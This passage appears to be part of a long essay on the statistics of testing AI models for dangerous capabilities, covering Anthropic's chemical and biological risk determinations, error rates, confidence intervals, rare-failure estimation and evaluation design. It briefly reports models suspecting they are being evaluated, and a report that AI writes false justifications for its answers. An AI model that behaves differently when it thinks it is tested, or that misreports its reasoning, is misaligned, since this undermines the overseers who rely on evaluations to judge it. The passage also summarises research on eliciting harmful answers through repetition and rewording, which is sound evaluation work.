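The remaining evidence was the judgement of people who had worked with the model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that the decision rested mostly on the model's failings in red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic calls four failings disqualifying: weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, unreliable accounts of published findings and plans that ignore practical limits.

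Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists put the model level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No one gave it a 4. This scale could show the claim false, since a 4 would be the kind of help the threshold describes. But Anthropic doesn't say whether one 4 would have been enough. For a rule-out claim, the highest rating matters more than the median, because an attacker needs only one successful way of working with the model. The chemists' disagreement suggests that how much the model helps depends a good deal on who is asking the questions.

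In another exercise, five biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the teams had specialists in plant disease and three didn't. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This result is close to what CB-2 describes, though the task was defensive and there were only five teams. If Anthropic had said beforehand that indistinguishable plans would count as crossing the threshold, it would have had to explain this result or change its conclusion.

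The list of weaknesses has a similar problem. Anthropic added two of the four for Mythos 5.1, after the red-teaming. They may be real, and red-teaming is meant to find them. But a company that can add to the list after each model can keep finding reasons why the latest one doesn't qualify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, relies on the same weaknesses, so readers at least have a fixed list to compare with the next model.

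The November system card for Mythos 5.2 left the question open. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but asked what higher number would have put it above. He also doubted that the method would reveal in advance when a model would cross the threshold, because each new model is only a little better than the last. Ten successive improvements of 10% would make a model about 2.6 times as capable, though no single comparison would look alarming. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing every new model with the same earlier model.

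Some numbers in the November results could have served as a limit. In a 16-hour exercise, graders estimated that matching the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Before testing its next model, Anthropic could announce the feasibility score at which it would treat CB-2 as crossed, and graders could then check whether the model reaches it.

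## Setting the decision rule when results vary by chance

Even if a developer announces a limit before testing, the same model may score above it on one run of the test and below it on another. Language models choose their words partly at random, and testers use only a sample of the possible tasks. Suppose a developer claims that its model succeeds at fewer than half of a large class of dangerous tasks, and the model passes 12 out of 30. The claim may be true, or the developer may have been lucky with those 30 tasks. Someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be, and the decision is of little use if they make it after seeing the score.

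### Why no run of results strictly refutes a probability

Popper ran into this problem in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He had argued that a scientific statement must rule out some possible observation, but a statement about a probability rules out no finite run of results. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each task, independently of the others, the chance that it fails 30 in a row is about one in a billion. Thirty straight failures are therefore unlikely but don't contradict the claim, and we should expect such a run in a long enough series of tests. Someone defending the claim can always reply that the failures are an unusual stretch of a longer series.

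Popper saw that people could use this excuse to explain anything. Someone could even claim that particles move at random and have all just happened to obey the law of gravity during our stretch of cosmic history. The chance of this is tiny, but if the universe lasts long enough, such a stretch will almost certainly occur. Popper dismissed such explanations as metaphysics. Yet physicists use probabilities successfully, and they know well enough when to reject an assumed probability.

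His solution was that physicists follow a rule that doesn't follow from logic. They agree to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out, and never to explain an effect they can reproduce at will as a string of accidents. A single freak result might be chance or a measurement error, but if experimenters can produce the same deviation whenever they like, the probability estimate is false.

The rule doesn't specify how improbable is too improbable, but Popper thought this hardly mattered in physics, where the numbers are enormous. Suppose testers reject a claimed pass rate of 50% when they see so few passes that a result that low would occur less than 5% of the time if the claim were true. With a million trials, they would reject the claim at a pass rate of about 49.92%. Changing 5% to 0.1% would lower the cut-off only to 49.85%. With 30 trials, the same change lowers the cut-off from 10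 passes to 6. People who test AI models usually have tens or hundreds of tasks, so the probability they choose can decide whether they reject a claim.

### A rule with two kinds of error

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published a way to choose the cut-off based on how often a tester using it would be wrong. Suppose a model is over the threshold if it would succeed at 50% or more of a large class of tasks. The tester can make a false clearance, by declaring a model below the threshold when it isn't, or raise a false alarm, by failing to clear a model that is below it. Under Neyman and Pearson's method, the tester sets the highest acceptable rate for the worse error, then chooses the test that makes the other error as rare as possible.

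The table shows what happens if testers allow false clearances at most 5% of the time.

| Number of tasks | Most passes that still clear the model | False clearance, if the true rate is 50% | False alarm, if the true rate is 40% | False alarm, if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 4.9% | 71% | 27% |
| 300 | 135 | 4.7% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

A dangerous model is hardest to catch when its true rate is exactly at the threshold. With 30 tasks, a model with a true rate of 60% would be cleared only about 0.3% of the time. The test's weakness is false alarms, since it would fail to clear most models with a true rate of 40%. Testers could reduce false alarms by raising the cut-off, but they would then clear dangerous models more often. To reduce both errors, they need more tasks or better ones.

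Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two errors to whoever would bear the consequences. If a false clearance could contribute to an epidemic and a false alarm would delay a release by a month, a tester should accept many false alarms. A developer could publish a table like this one before testing so that outsiders would know what the test could detect.

The method guarantees only that people who follow it won't be wrong too often. It treats all results on the same side of the cut-off alike, so a model that passes 10 tasks gets the same verdict as one that passes none.

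### What 12 passes out of 30 supports

A confidence interval preserves more of the information. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for pass rates, contains every true rate *r* that is reasonably consistent with the observed rate *x* in *n* tasks. At the 95% level, that means every *r* for which

|*x* − *r*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

For 30 tasks and a true rate of 50%, the right-hand side is 17.9 percentage points. A score of 12 out of 30, or 40%, is 10 points away, so 50% stays in the interval, which runs from about 25% to 58%. The developer hasn't shown that its model's true rate is below 50%. If the model passes 120 out of 300 tasks, which is also 40%, the right-hand side shrinks to 5.7 points and 50% falls outside the interval, which now runs from about 35% to 46%.

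Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science, has argued since the 1990s that we should also ask how severely a test has probed a claim. A result supports a claim only if the test would probably have gone worse for the claim had it been false. The claim "below 50%" is hardest to expose as false when the true rate is 50%. A model with that rate would pass more than 12 tasks out of 30 about 82% of the time, so 12 passes test the claim with a severity of 82%. The same result tests weaker and stronger claims to different degrees.

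| Claim about the true rate | Severity after 12 passes in 30 | Severity after 120 passes in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 64% | 95% |
| Below 50% | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| Below 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The small test gave good evidence that the model's true rate is below 60%, which might be enough for some decisions, but poor evidence for the claim the developer wanted to make.

Severity also depends on factors besides the number of tasks, such as how well testers elicit the model's capabilities. If weak elicitation means a capable model would pass a test only 30% of the time, a failure tests the claim "the model can't do this" with a severity of only 30%. Testers who used poor prompts would estimate the wrong quantity, even if they calculated their interval perfectly.

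### The Bayesian reply

Someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know how probable it is that the model is over the line, given the results. Bayesian statisticians object that error rates don't provide this probability. Calculating it requires a prior probability for each possible true rate. If an analyst treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test, then after 12 passes in 30 the probability that the true rate is below 50% is about 86%.

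Another analyst might count an earlier, weaker model's 18 passes on 30 similar tasks as if they belonged to the new model. That makes 30 passes in 60, and a probability of exactly 50% that the new model is over the line. Either analyst can then weigh their probability (14% for the first) against the cost of precautions. Neyman and Pearson's error rates can't be used this way, because they aren't probabilities that a given model is dangerous.

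Confusing a rule's false-clearance rate with the share of cleared models that are over the line can lead to bad mistakes. Suppose that of every 100 models developers submit for testing, 90 have a true rate of exactly 50% and 10 have a true rate of 30%. Testers who apply the 30-task rule will clear about 4 of the 90 and 7 of the 10. Nearly 40% of the models they clear will be over the line, even though the rule's false-clearance rate is only 5%.

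Bayesians also object that error rates depend on what the tester planned to do. Suppose one tester plans to set 30 tasks and sees 12 passes, while another plans to stop at the twelfth pass, which comes on the thirtieth task. If the model's true pass rate were 50%, the chance of a result at least this favourable to the developer would be 18% under the first plan and 13% under the second. A Bayesian with a given prior would draw the same conclusion from both tests, and would find it absurd for the tester's private intention to affect that conclusion.

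Mayo replies that intentions matter because a tester who may stop whenever the numbers look good can find support for almost anything. She also denies that the proportion of safe models in a group measures how well a test has probed a claim about one of them. Her side objects mainly to the prior. Two competent analysts using different priors got 86% and 50% from the same data, and a developer that wants to release its model could choose whichever prior it liked.

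That complaint is especially strong when companies judge their own models. A company that publishes its cut-off and error rates has less room to adjust its reasoning later. But a 5% error rate doesn't mean a 95% chance of safety, as we saw in the example of the 100 models. If a developer publishes its rule beforehand and its full counts afterwards, readers can combine the results with their own priors.

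### Who has to prove what

Passing 12 of 30 tasks doesn't establish whether a model's true pass rate is above or below 50%, so the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof.

| Result | 95% interval | Verdict if developers must show that the model is below the line | Verdict if critics must show that it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 30 | 25% to 58% | Over the line | Below the line |
| 120 of 300 | 35% to 46% | Below the line | Below the line |
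| 180 of 300 | 54% to 65% | Over the line | Over the line |

The Boston laboratory trial illustrates the problem. Its interval for the ratio of success rates with and without AI ran from 0.24 to 2.62. A developer required to show that AI less than doubled the success rate would have failed, because the interval includes 2. So would a critic required to show that AI helped at all, because the interval also includes 1.

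The burden of proof also affects how much testing gets done, because a developer who controls the testing has more reason to run many tasks if it has to show safety than if critics have to show danger. Suppose the developer sets only five tasks. If critics have to show danger, the model must pass all five for the whole interval to lie above 50%. A model with a true rate of 80% would do that about 33% of the time, so about two out of three such models would not be flagged. If the developer has to show safety, the small test works against it, since the model would have to fail all five tasks to be cleared.

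Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known weapons because it couldn't be sure that the model lacked the ability. With this approach, a developer may have to apply safeguards to many harmless models while it collects evidence. That drawback is easier to accept for thresholds about mass casualties than for less serious ones, such as a threshold about rude answers.

### Safety margins

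An interval allows for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's answers, but not for users who find better prompts than the testers did or for improvements to the model before the next test. Developers can allow for these by setting their threshold for action below the level they fear.

Suppose the danger begins at a success rate of 50%. A developer expects outsiders to eventually get 6 percentage points more out of the model, and updates to add another 4 before the next test. It should then leave a 10-point margin by requiring the whole interval to lie below 40%. With 300 tasks, the model can pass at most 103, compared with 133 without the margin. With 30 tasks, it can pass at most 6 instead of 9. The model that passed 120 out of 300 would qualify without the margin but not with it.

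The margin makes testers more likely to fail to clear a model that they should clear. If a model's true rate is 35%, testers using 300 tasks would fail to clear it about 57% of the time with the margin, but almost never without one. The developer can lower that figure by using more tasks, or by finding better prompts itself so that it needs a smaller margin.

A developer should give the reason for each part of the margin, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the margin is big enough. Giving the reasons also lets critics test the margin as another prediction. For example, if the developer estimated that others could get 6 more points out of the model, an outside team that got 15 more would refute that estimate.

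### Failures too rare to see

A threshold of 50% is comparatively easy to test. Safety thresholds often concern failures that must almost never happen, such as a model giving usable instructions for a weapon, and testers may see none at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean record at the 95% level, set this equal to 0.05. The answer is close to

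*p* = 3/*n*

300 trials without a failure leave an upper bound of about 1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million in all if one of them fails. If an expert took five minutes to check each answer, three million answers would take about 125 working years. Automatic graders are much faster, but they make mistakes, and a grader that overlooks one failure in five could make a run that contains a failure look clean.

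A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high, since a model that answers a billion queries a day would then fail about 1,000 times a day. The bound also holds only if the trials resemble the model's real use. Someone trying to misuse a model doesn't pick prompts at random, so millions of ordinary conversations provide little evidence of how the model would respond to a determined attacker.

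Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 87%. But if 2% of prompts always work and the rest never do, repeating one randomly chosen prompt 100 times still gives only a 2% chance of success. Testers therefore need to know how the success rate varies across prompts as well as its average.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) measured this for five open-weight models by asking each one 313 harmful questions, without trying to get around its training, and collecting 10,000 answers to each question. When the researchers took only the model's single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. Across all 10,000 answers, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions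 and Qwen to 64%. A test with one answer per question would have made the two models look equally safe, and both much safer than they were for a user who repeats a question many times.

These percentages depend heavily on the accuracy of the automatic grader. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model will appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of the questions. The grader has to be more accurate the more often testers repeat a question. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes.

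Small changes in wording can matter even more than repetition. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each question in 25 ordinary ways. For one question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst rewording. Testers could have seen three million harmless answers to the original question without learning that rewording it was so risky.

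### Estimating what direct testing misses

Researchers have borrowed several shortcuts from other fields that deal with rare events. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which works in three steps:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal calculations, so that it gives harmful answers often.
2. Collect answers from the unsafe version.
3. Count each harmful answer in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the unsafe version.

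Suppose the unsafe version gives 250 harmful answers out of 500, and the original model was 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 250/5,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. Drawing 500 answers directly from the original would yield no harmful answers about 95% of the time. In Angell and colleagues' tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers seldom have, and it can underestimate the rate if the unsafe version rarely fails in the ways that the original does.

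*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need an unsafe version of the model. It examines half-finished answers from the original model and uses more of the testing budget on those that seem to be heading for a failure. Identifying those answers still requires access to the model's internal workings.

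Outsiders can use a method from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), which needs only the model's answers. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Testers send random prompts, keep the tenth that produce the worst behaviour, make variations on those, and repeat the selection. If they reach the target behaviour after four steps, its estimated probability is 1/10 to the fourth power, or one in 10,000. The researchers applied the method to excessively long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations.

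Eshra and colleagues' estimates varied greatly with how they generated the random prompts, so they advise against reading the estimates as rates of failure in real use. Testers can still use the same set of prompts to compare models. A safety threshold of "fewer than one failure in a million" has no definite meaning until the developer specifies which prompts it covers.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large release

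In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly researchers at Anthropic, tried to predict failures among far more queries than they had tested. They estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% is a much stronger warning than a query with a probability of one in a billion, even if both have produced only safe answers so far.

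They then estimated how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many kinds of data, −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ *Q*(*n*) has halved, from 8 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be 2 for one query in 10,000 and 1 for one in 100,000. A developer could therefore use a test of 1,000 queries in which nothing went wrong to predict that the worst of 100,000 queries would elicit the behavior about one time in ten.

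Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in each test. Their main experiments covered four Claude models and 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each substance. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

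These results are impressive for a forecast of unseen events, but most of them concern a quantity that is easier to measure than real danger. To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence or a key word in it. In a smaller experiment, they counted any answer that contained the key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

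The forecasts also assume that future queries will come from the same source as the tested ones. A new kind of jailbreak would break that assumption, and attackers have a strong incentive to find one. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, but a popular model answers billions of queries.

Angell and colleagues later replaced the single sentence with their estimates of the chance of any harmful answer. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But there were only 309 original questions, and the researchers split the rewordings at random, so most questions probably had versions in both groups. Predicting failures on entirely new questions would be a harder test.

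A company that already has users can check its predictions against real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write its own. It then uses the rate of failures in these answers to forecast the new model's failure rate after release. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in advance. Across the GPT-5 series, including releases it analysed only afterwards, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were around a factor of ten.

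A prediction of this kind has a baseline, a quantity and a clear way to fail. A company can also use the size of past errors to set a margin. If it wants a behaviour to occur in fewer than one in 10,000 messages, and its worst forecasts have been wrong by a factor of ten, it should wait until the simulated rate is below one in 100,000. That rate is close to the method's limit, as OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. For rarer and more serious failures, it still relies on people who deliberately try to cause them. Outsiders can do something similar with public conversations, though less accurately. OpenAI's average error was a factor of 2.44 with a public collection and 1.75 with its own recent data.

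### When 300 tasks are worth fewer

All the intervals so far assume that each task gives independent evidence, which is seldom true. A test of hacking ability might contain 30 programs with ten tasks on each. A model that understands a program will tend to pass all ten tasks, and one that doesn't will fail them. If each group has *m* tasks and the correlation between results in the same group is *ρ*, then *n* tasks are worth only about

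*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If a test has 300 tasks in groups of ten, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, it gives about as much information as 55 independent tasks. The 95% confidence interval around a score of 120 out of 300 widens from 35–46% to about 28–53%. A developer that ignored the grouping would announce that the model's true success rate was below 50% when the evidence didn't establish that.

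Running 30 tasks ten times each produces 300 results, but they mostly show how well the model does on those 30 tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical framework in February 2026. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most capability thresholds concern generalized accuracy, because an attacker isn't limited to the developer's list of tasks.

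NIST recommends considering statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. These can give narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions. The UK AI Security Institute has released software for a related Bayesian approach, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe in *HiBayES*. It explicitly models the grouping of attempts within tasks and tasks within subjects. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, found that methods that ignore this structure can produce differences between AI models that aren't real.

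### Looking early and choosing the best run

Testers can also undermine a good rule by checking the results as they come in and stopping when they like what they see. Suppose a model's true rate is exactly 50%, and testers will clear it if the whole 95% interval lies below 50%. If they check once, at the end, they will wrongly clear it about 2.5% of the time. If they check five times at regular intervals and stop as soon as the result meets the rule, the error rate rises to about 7%. With ten checks, it rises to nearly 10%. With no limit on the number of checks or tasks, they would almost certainly clear the model eventually.

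A simple remedy is to divide the permitted error rate among the planned looks. For example, testers who plan five looks can allow a 0.5% error rate at each, which keeps the total at or below 2.5%. Medical researchers use more efficient versions of this method in trials they may stop early. The same arithmetic applies when a developer tests many thresholds at once.

Choosing among set-ups causes a similar distortion. Suppose testers try 20 prompts on the same 30 tasks, each prompt has a true success rate of 40%, and the scores vary independently. By chance alone, the best prompt will score about 57% and the worst about 23%. A developer that reported only the worst score, 7 passes out of 30, would get an interval of 12% to 41% and could claim that its model was well below the threshold.

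Testers need to find the best prompt, since attackers will look for it too, but the highest score among the prompts they try is partly luck. They should therefore choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report its score on another. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, describes failure to do this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five tasks to explore, 70–80% of the tasks to tune the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result.

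The guide also recommends fixing the research plan before testing begins, running several trials of each task, calculating how many tasks the test needs, and reporting the uncertainty. It draws on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a longer set of draft practices that NIST opened for public comment in January 2026. But interpreting results is outside the guide's scope, so a developer could follow all of this advice and still choose its cut-off after seeing the score.

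Reserving tasks for the final result makes the test smaller. If a developer has 300 tasks and reserves 75, a score of 30 out of 75 gives an interval of about 30% to 51%, which no longer excludes 50%. To exclude 50% with a score of 40%, the developer would have to reserve about 100 independent tasks, and considerably more if the tasks came in related groups. The guide treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and says that a developer with many tasks can use a smaller share of them for tuning.

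## Testing systems with many capabilities and many conditions of use

Even a carefully obtained score of 30 out of 75 measures only one kind of ability in one kind of set-up. A developer has to judge a model that has hundreds of abilities and that people will use in ways the developer never tried. Statisticians call a problem high-dimensional when many quantities in it can vary separately, and this applies to AI models in two respects. First, their abilities don't all improve together. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, designed RNA sequences better than most specialists who took the same test, but experts still faulted its strategic judgement. Second, a model's behaviour depends on many conditions, such as the tools it has, the language of the request and whether it identifies the task as a possible test.

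### Over a million combinations

Suppose a tester lists 20 conditions that can each be on or off, such as internet access, a long conversation or a request in a language other than English. These conditions have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing a single task for one minute under each combination, one after another, would take about two years. Adding another condition would double the number of combinations.

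Testers can skip most combinations of conditions if failures depend on only a few conditions at once. Software engineers rely on this in pairwise testing. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, each with four possible settings, for a total of 760. Eight well-chosen combinations cover all 760. If a model always misbehaves when it has internet access and the conversation is long, at least one of the eight tests will expose it.

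Failures that need more conditions are harder to find. If a failure needs five particular settings at once, it occurs in one in 32 combinations, and a hundred combinations picked at random will include it about 96% of the time. If it needs ten settings, the figure drops to about 9%, and if it needs all 20, to about one in 10,000. So a developer that tests a hundred combinations and reports no failures should state its assumption that failures depend on only a few settings.

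Testers can't control every condition, either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. The rates ranged from 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but only from 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI examined from real use of Codex, its coding agent. If testers could never turn that suspicion off, they couldn't test half of the million combinations, including most of those that occur in real use.

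### How many observations it takes to refute a theory

Popper met a version of this problem in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He wanted to compare theories that he couldn't rank by inclusion, so he counted how many observations it takes to refute each one. For example, suppose a theory says that a planet's orbit is a circle. An astronomer can draw a circle through any three positions of the planet that don't lie in a straight line, but a fourth position can refute the theory by falling off that circle. Popper called the number of observations that a theory can always accommodate its dimension, so the circle theory has a dimension of three. Refuting a theory takes at least one more observation than its dimension.

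| Theory about the curve | Quantities left free | Observations needed to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It is a straight line. | 2 | 3 |
| It is a circle. | 3 (two for the centre, one for the radius) | 4 |
| It is a parabola. | 4 | 5 |
| It is an ellipse. | 5 | 6 |

Neither a circle nor a parabola is a kind of the other, so inclusion can't rank those two theories. By dimension, the circle theory is easier to refute. Popper thought that Johannes Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses, benefited from starting with circles. The circle theory was precise enough to conflict with the observations, and Kepler learned from the conflict where to look next. If he had started with a more flexible curve, he might have found nothing.

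A theory's dimension can be lowered in two ways. An astronomer who predicts that a planet's orbit is a circle can require the circle to pass through a position already observed, which leaves two quantities free. An astronomer who predicts an ellipse can predict a circle instead. Both changes make the next observation more decisive, but only the second adds to the theory itself, since the first just adds a fact about one planet. Similarly, a developer can make its forecast for the next model easier to refute by building in last year's score, but this doesn't make the forecast more informative about other companies' models.

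For a prediction about AI, we count the adjustable terms in the prediction and ignore the billions of weights in the model. "Scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute" has two adjustable terms, so it can fit the scores of any two models, and a third model can contradict it. If the developer adds terms for the quality of the data, the amount of later training and the skill of the testers, the formula has five terms and can fit any five scores. Testing it then takes at least six models measured in the same way, and a developer may not have that many.

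The same count applies to claims about many abilities. Suppose a developer claims that one general ability determines a model's scores on 20 benchmarks, and has already used older models to work out how each score depends on that ability. For a new model, only the level of the ability is unknown. The developer needs one score to fix that level, and any of the other 19 could contradict the claim. If the developer allows five separate abilities, it needs five scores to fix their levels, which leaves 15 that could contradict the claim. If it allows 20, it needs all 20 scores, so none are left to contradict the claim.

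The comparison needs care because test scores, unlike Popper's points, are not exact. Three noisy scores will almost never lie on a straight line even if the true relationship is straight, so the developer also has to say how much scatter it will accept. The number of adjustable terms can also be a misleading guide to how easily a theory can be refuted. A wave whose only adjustable term is its frequency can pass as close as we like to almost any set of points between its crest and its trough, if we allow high enough frequencies. Once measurements have a margin of error, that theory is practically impossible to refute, although it has fewer adjustable terms than a straight line.

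### Twenty thresholds and one false alarm

A developer that gives each dangerous ability its own threshold avoids assuming that abilities rise together, but it then has to run many tests, and each can go wrong by chance. Take 20 independent tests that each have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a model that is below the line. If the model is below all 20 lines, the chance of at least one false alarm is

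1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The Bonferroni correction, the remedy for repeated looks at one test, also works here. Each test may then raise a false alarm only 0.25% of the time (5% divided by 20), which keeps the overall rate just under 5%. But testers must demand stronger evidence before raising any alarm, so they miss more real dangers. If scores follow a bell curve and each test originally caught a dangerous model 80% of the time, it will now catch one only 37% of the time. To get back to 80%, the developer would need a little over twice as many tasks in every test.

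Medical researchers correct for the number of tests because testing 20 drugs gives them 20 chances to announce a cure that doesn't work. A developer that releases a model only if it clears all 20 tests faces a different risk. A model that exceeds one threshold gets released only if the test for that threshold misses it, and the other 19 tests don't make that more likely. Correcting for the number of tests would reduce delays for harmless models but let more dangerous ones through.

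It takes less work to keep the tests unchanged and repeat any that raise an alarm, using new tasks. On average, a harmless model will raise one false alarm and so need one extra test. Counting only alarms that the second test confirms reduces the overall false alarm rate to 4.9%, and the two tests together catch a dangerous model 64% of the time, compared with 37% under Bonferroni's correction. If the second test has twice as many tasks, the detection rate rises to about 78%. The developer has to fix the number of repeats beforehand, or it could keep testing until a repeat raised no alarm.

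These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent, which can be true even when the abilities are correlated. A model that is good at chemistry may also be good at biology, but a lucky score on the chemistry test doesn't make a lucky score on the biology test more likely. Errors are correlated when tests share a flaw, such as the same faulty grader, and then false alarms tend to occur together, as do missed dangers.

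### One index

Testers can also combine all the scores into a single index. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, places models on one scale according to their results on many benchmarks. An index like this loses little information if a few underlying abilities explain most of the scores. Researchers test that with factor analysis, which psychologists developed in the early 1900s to study human intelligence. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, the method separates what tasks have in common from what is specific to each. In its simplest form, with scores expressed as distances from the average, it fits

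score of model *i* on benchmark *j* = *L*ⱼ × *g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *g*ᵢ is the model's general ability, *L*ⱼ (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the part of the score that general ability doesn't explain.

According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers in an early attempt used 29 language models and found three factors, which they identified as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension explained the most shared variation (33%) and correlated at 0.51 with reasoning. The three-factor model fitted the scores less well than social scientists normally accept, which the researchers attributed to the small sample. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto published a study of "observational scaling laws" using about 100 public models. They found that a few underlying abilities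 accounted for most of the differences in benchmark scores, and that these abilities rose steadily with training compute within each model family.

More recent evidence points to a single factor, general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so it explained at least 58% of the variance in each. The researchers took this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

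If general ability explains 75% of the variance in benchmark scores, knowing it is enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to tell whether a model is just above or just below a threshold. When scores on a benchmark typically differ from the average by 20 points, predictions based on each model's exact general ability will still typically be wrong by 10.

Because the sample ranges from weak models to strong ones, it also makes general ability look more important than it is for frontier models. In the example above, the variance is 400 (20 squared), of which general ability accounts for 300 and everything else for 100. Among frontier models, the standard deviation of general ability might be only a quarter as large, which would cut its contribution to the variance to about 19. If the rest stays at 100, general ability explains only 16% of the variance among these models.

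An average can also hide one very high score. A model that scores 50 on each of 20 tests has the same average as one that scores 48 on 19 of them and 88 on the last. If the last test is of designing viruses, the two models are very different. The ten benchmarks in the 2026 analysis all measured intelligence and practical skill, so they can't show whether honesty, or willingness to obey a harmful request, rises or falls with the general factor.

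### Separate tests and whole scenarios

Separate tests would catch the model that scored 88, if somebody had thought to include that test. Developers can also use the results to see which safeguard to strengthen, which they can't do with an index. But the tests cover only the dangers on the list, and they usually measure each ability alone, whereas an attacker needs several together. If an attack has ten steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the attack only 35% of the time. If the model always fails one step, a person working with it might find a way around that step.

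Trials of whole scenarios, such as the Boston laboratory trial and Anthropic's crop exercise, test combinations directly and include difficulties that benchmarks leave out. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas people at work have to deal with each other, find out what needs doing and change their goals along the way. Afterwards, they may still disagree about whether they did the job well.

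Testers can run only a few scenarios. Twenty trials without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%, and all 20 may use just one of the million combinations of conditions. A scenario's result is also hard to explain. If a team fails to protect the crop, the model may have given bad advice, or the team may have ignored good advice.

| Method | Claim it can refute | What it can miss |
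|---|---|---|
| One index | "The new model is no more capable overall than the last one." | A sharp rise in one ability |
| A battery of tests | "The model lacks this particular skill." | Dangers nobody listed, and skills that matter only in combination |
| Whole scenarios | "People with this model can't do this job, under these conditions." | The same job under other conditions |

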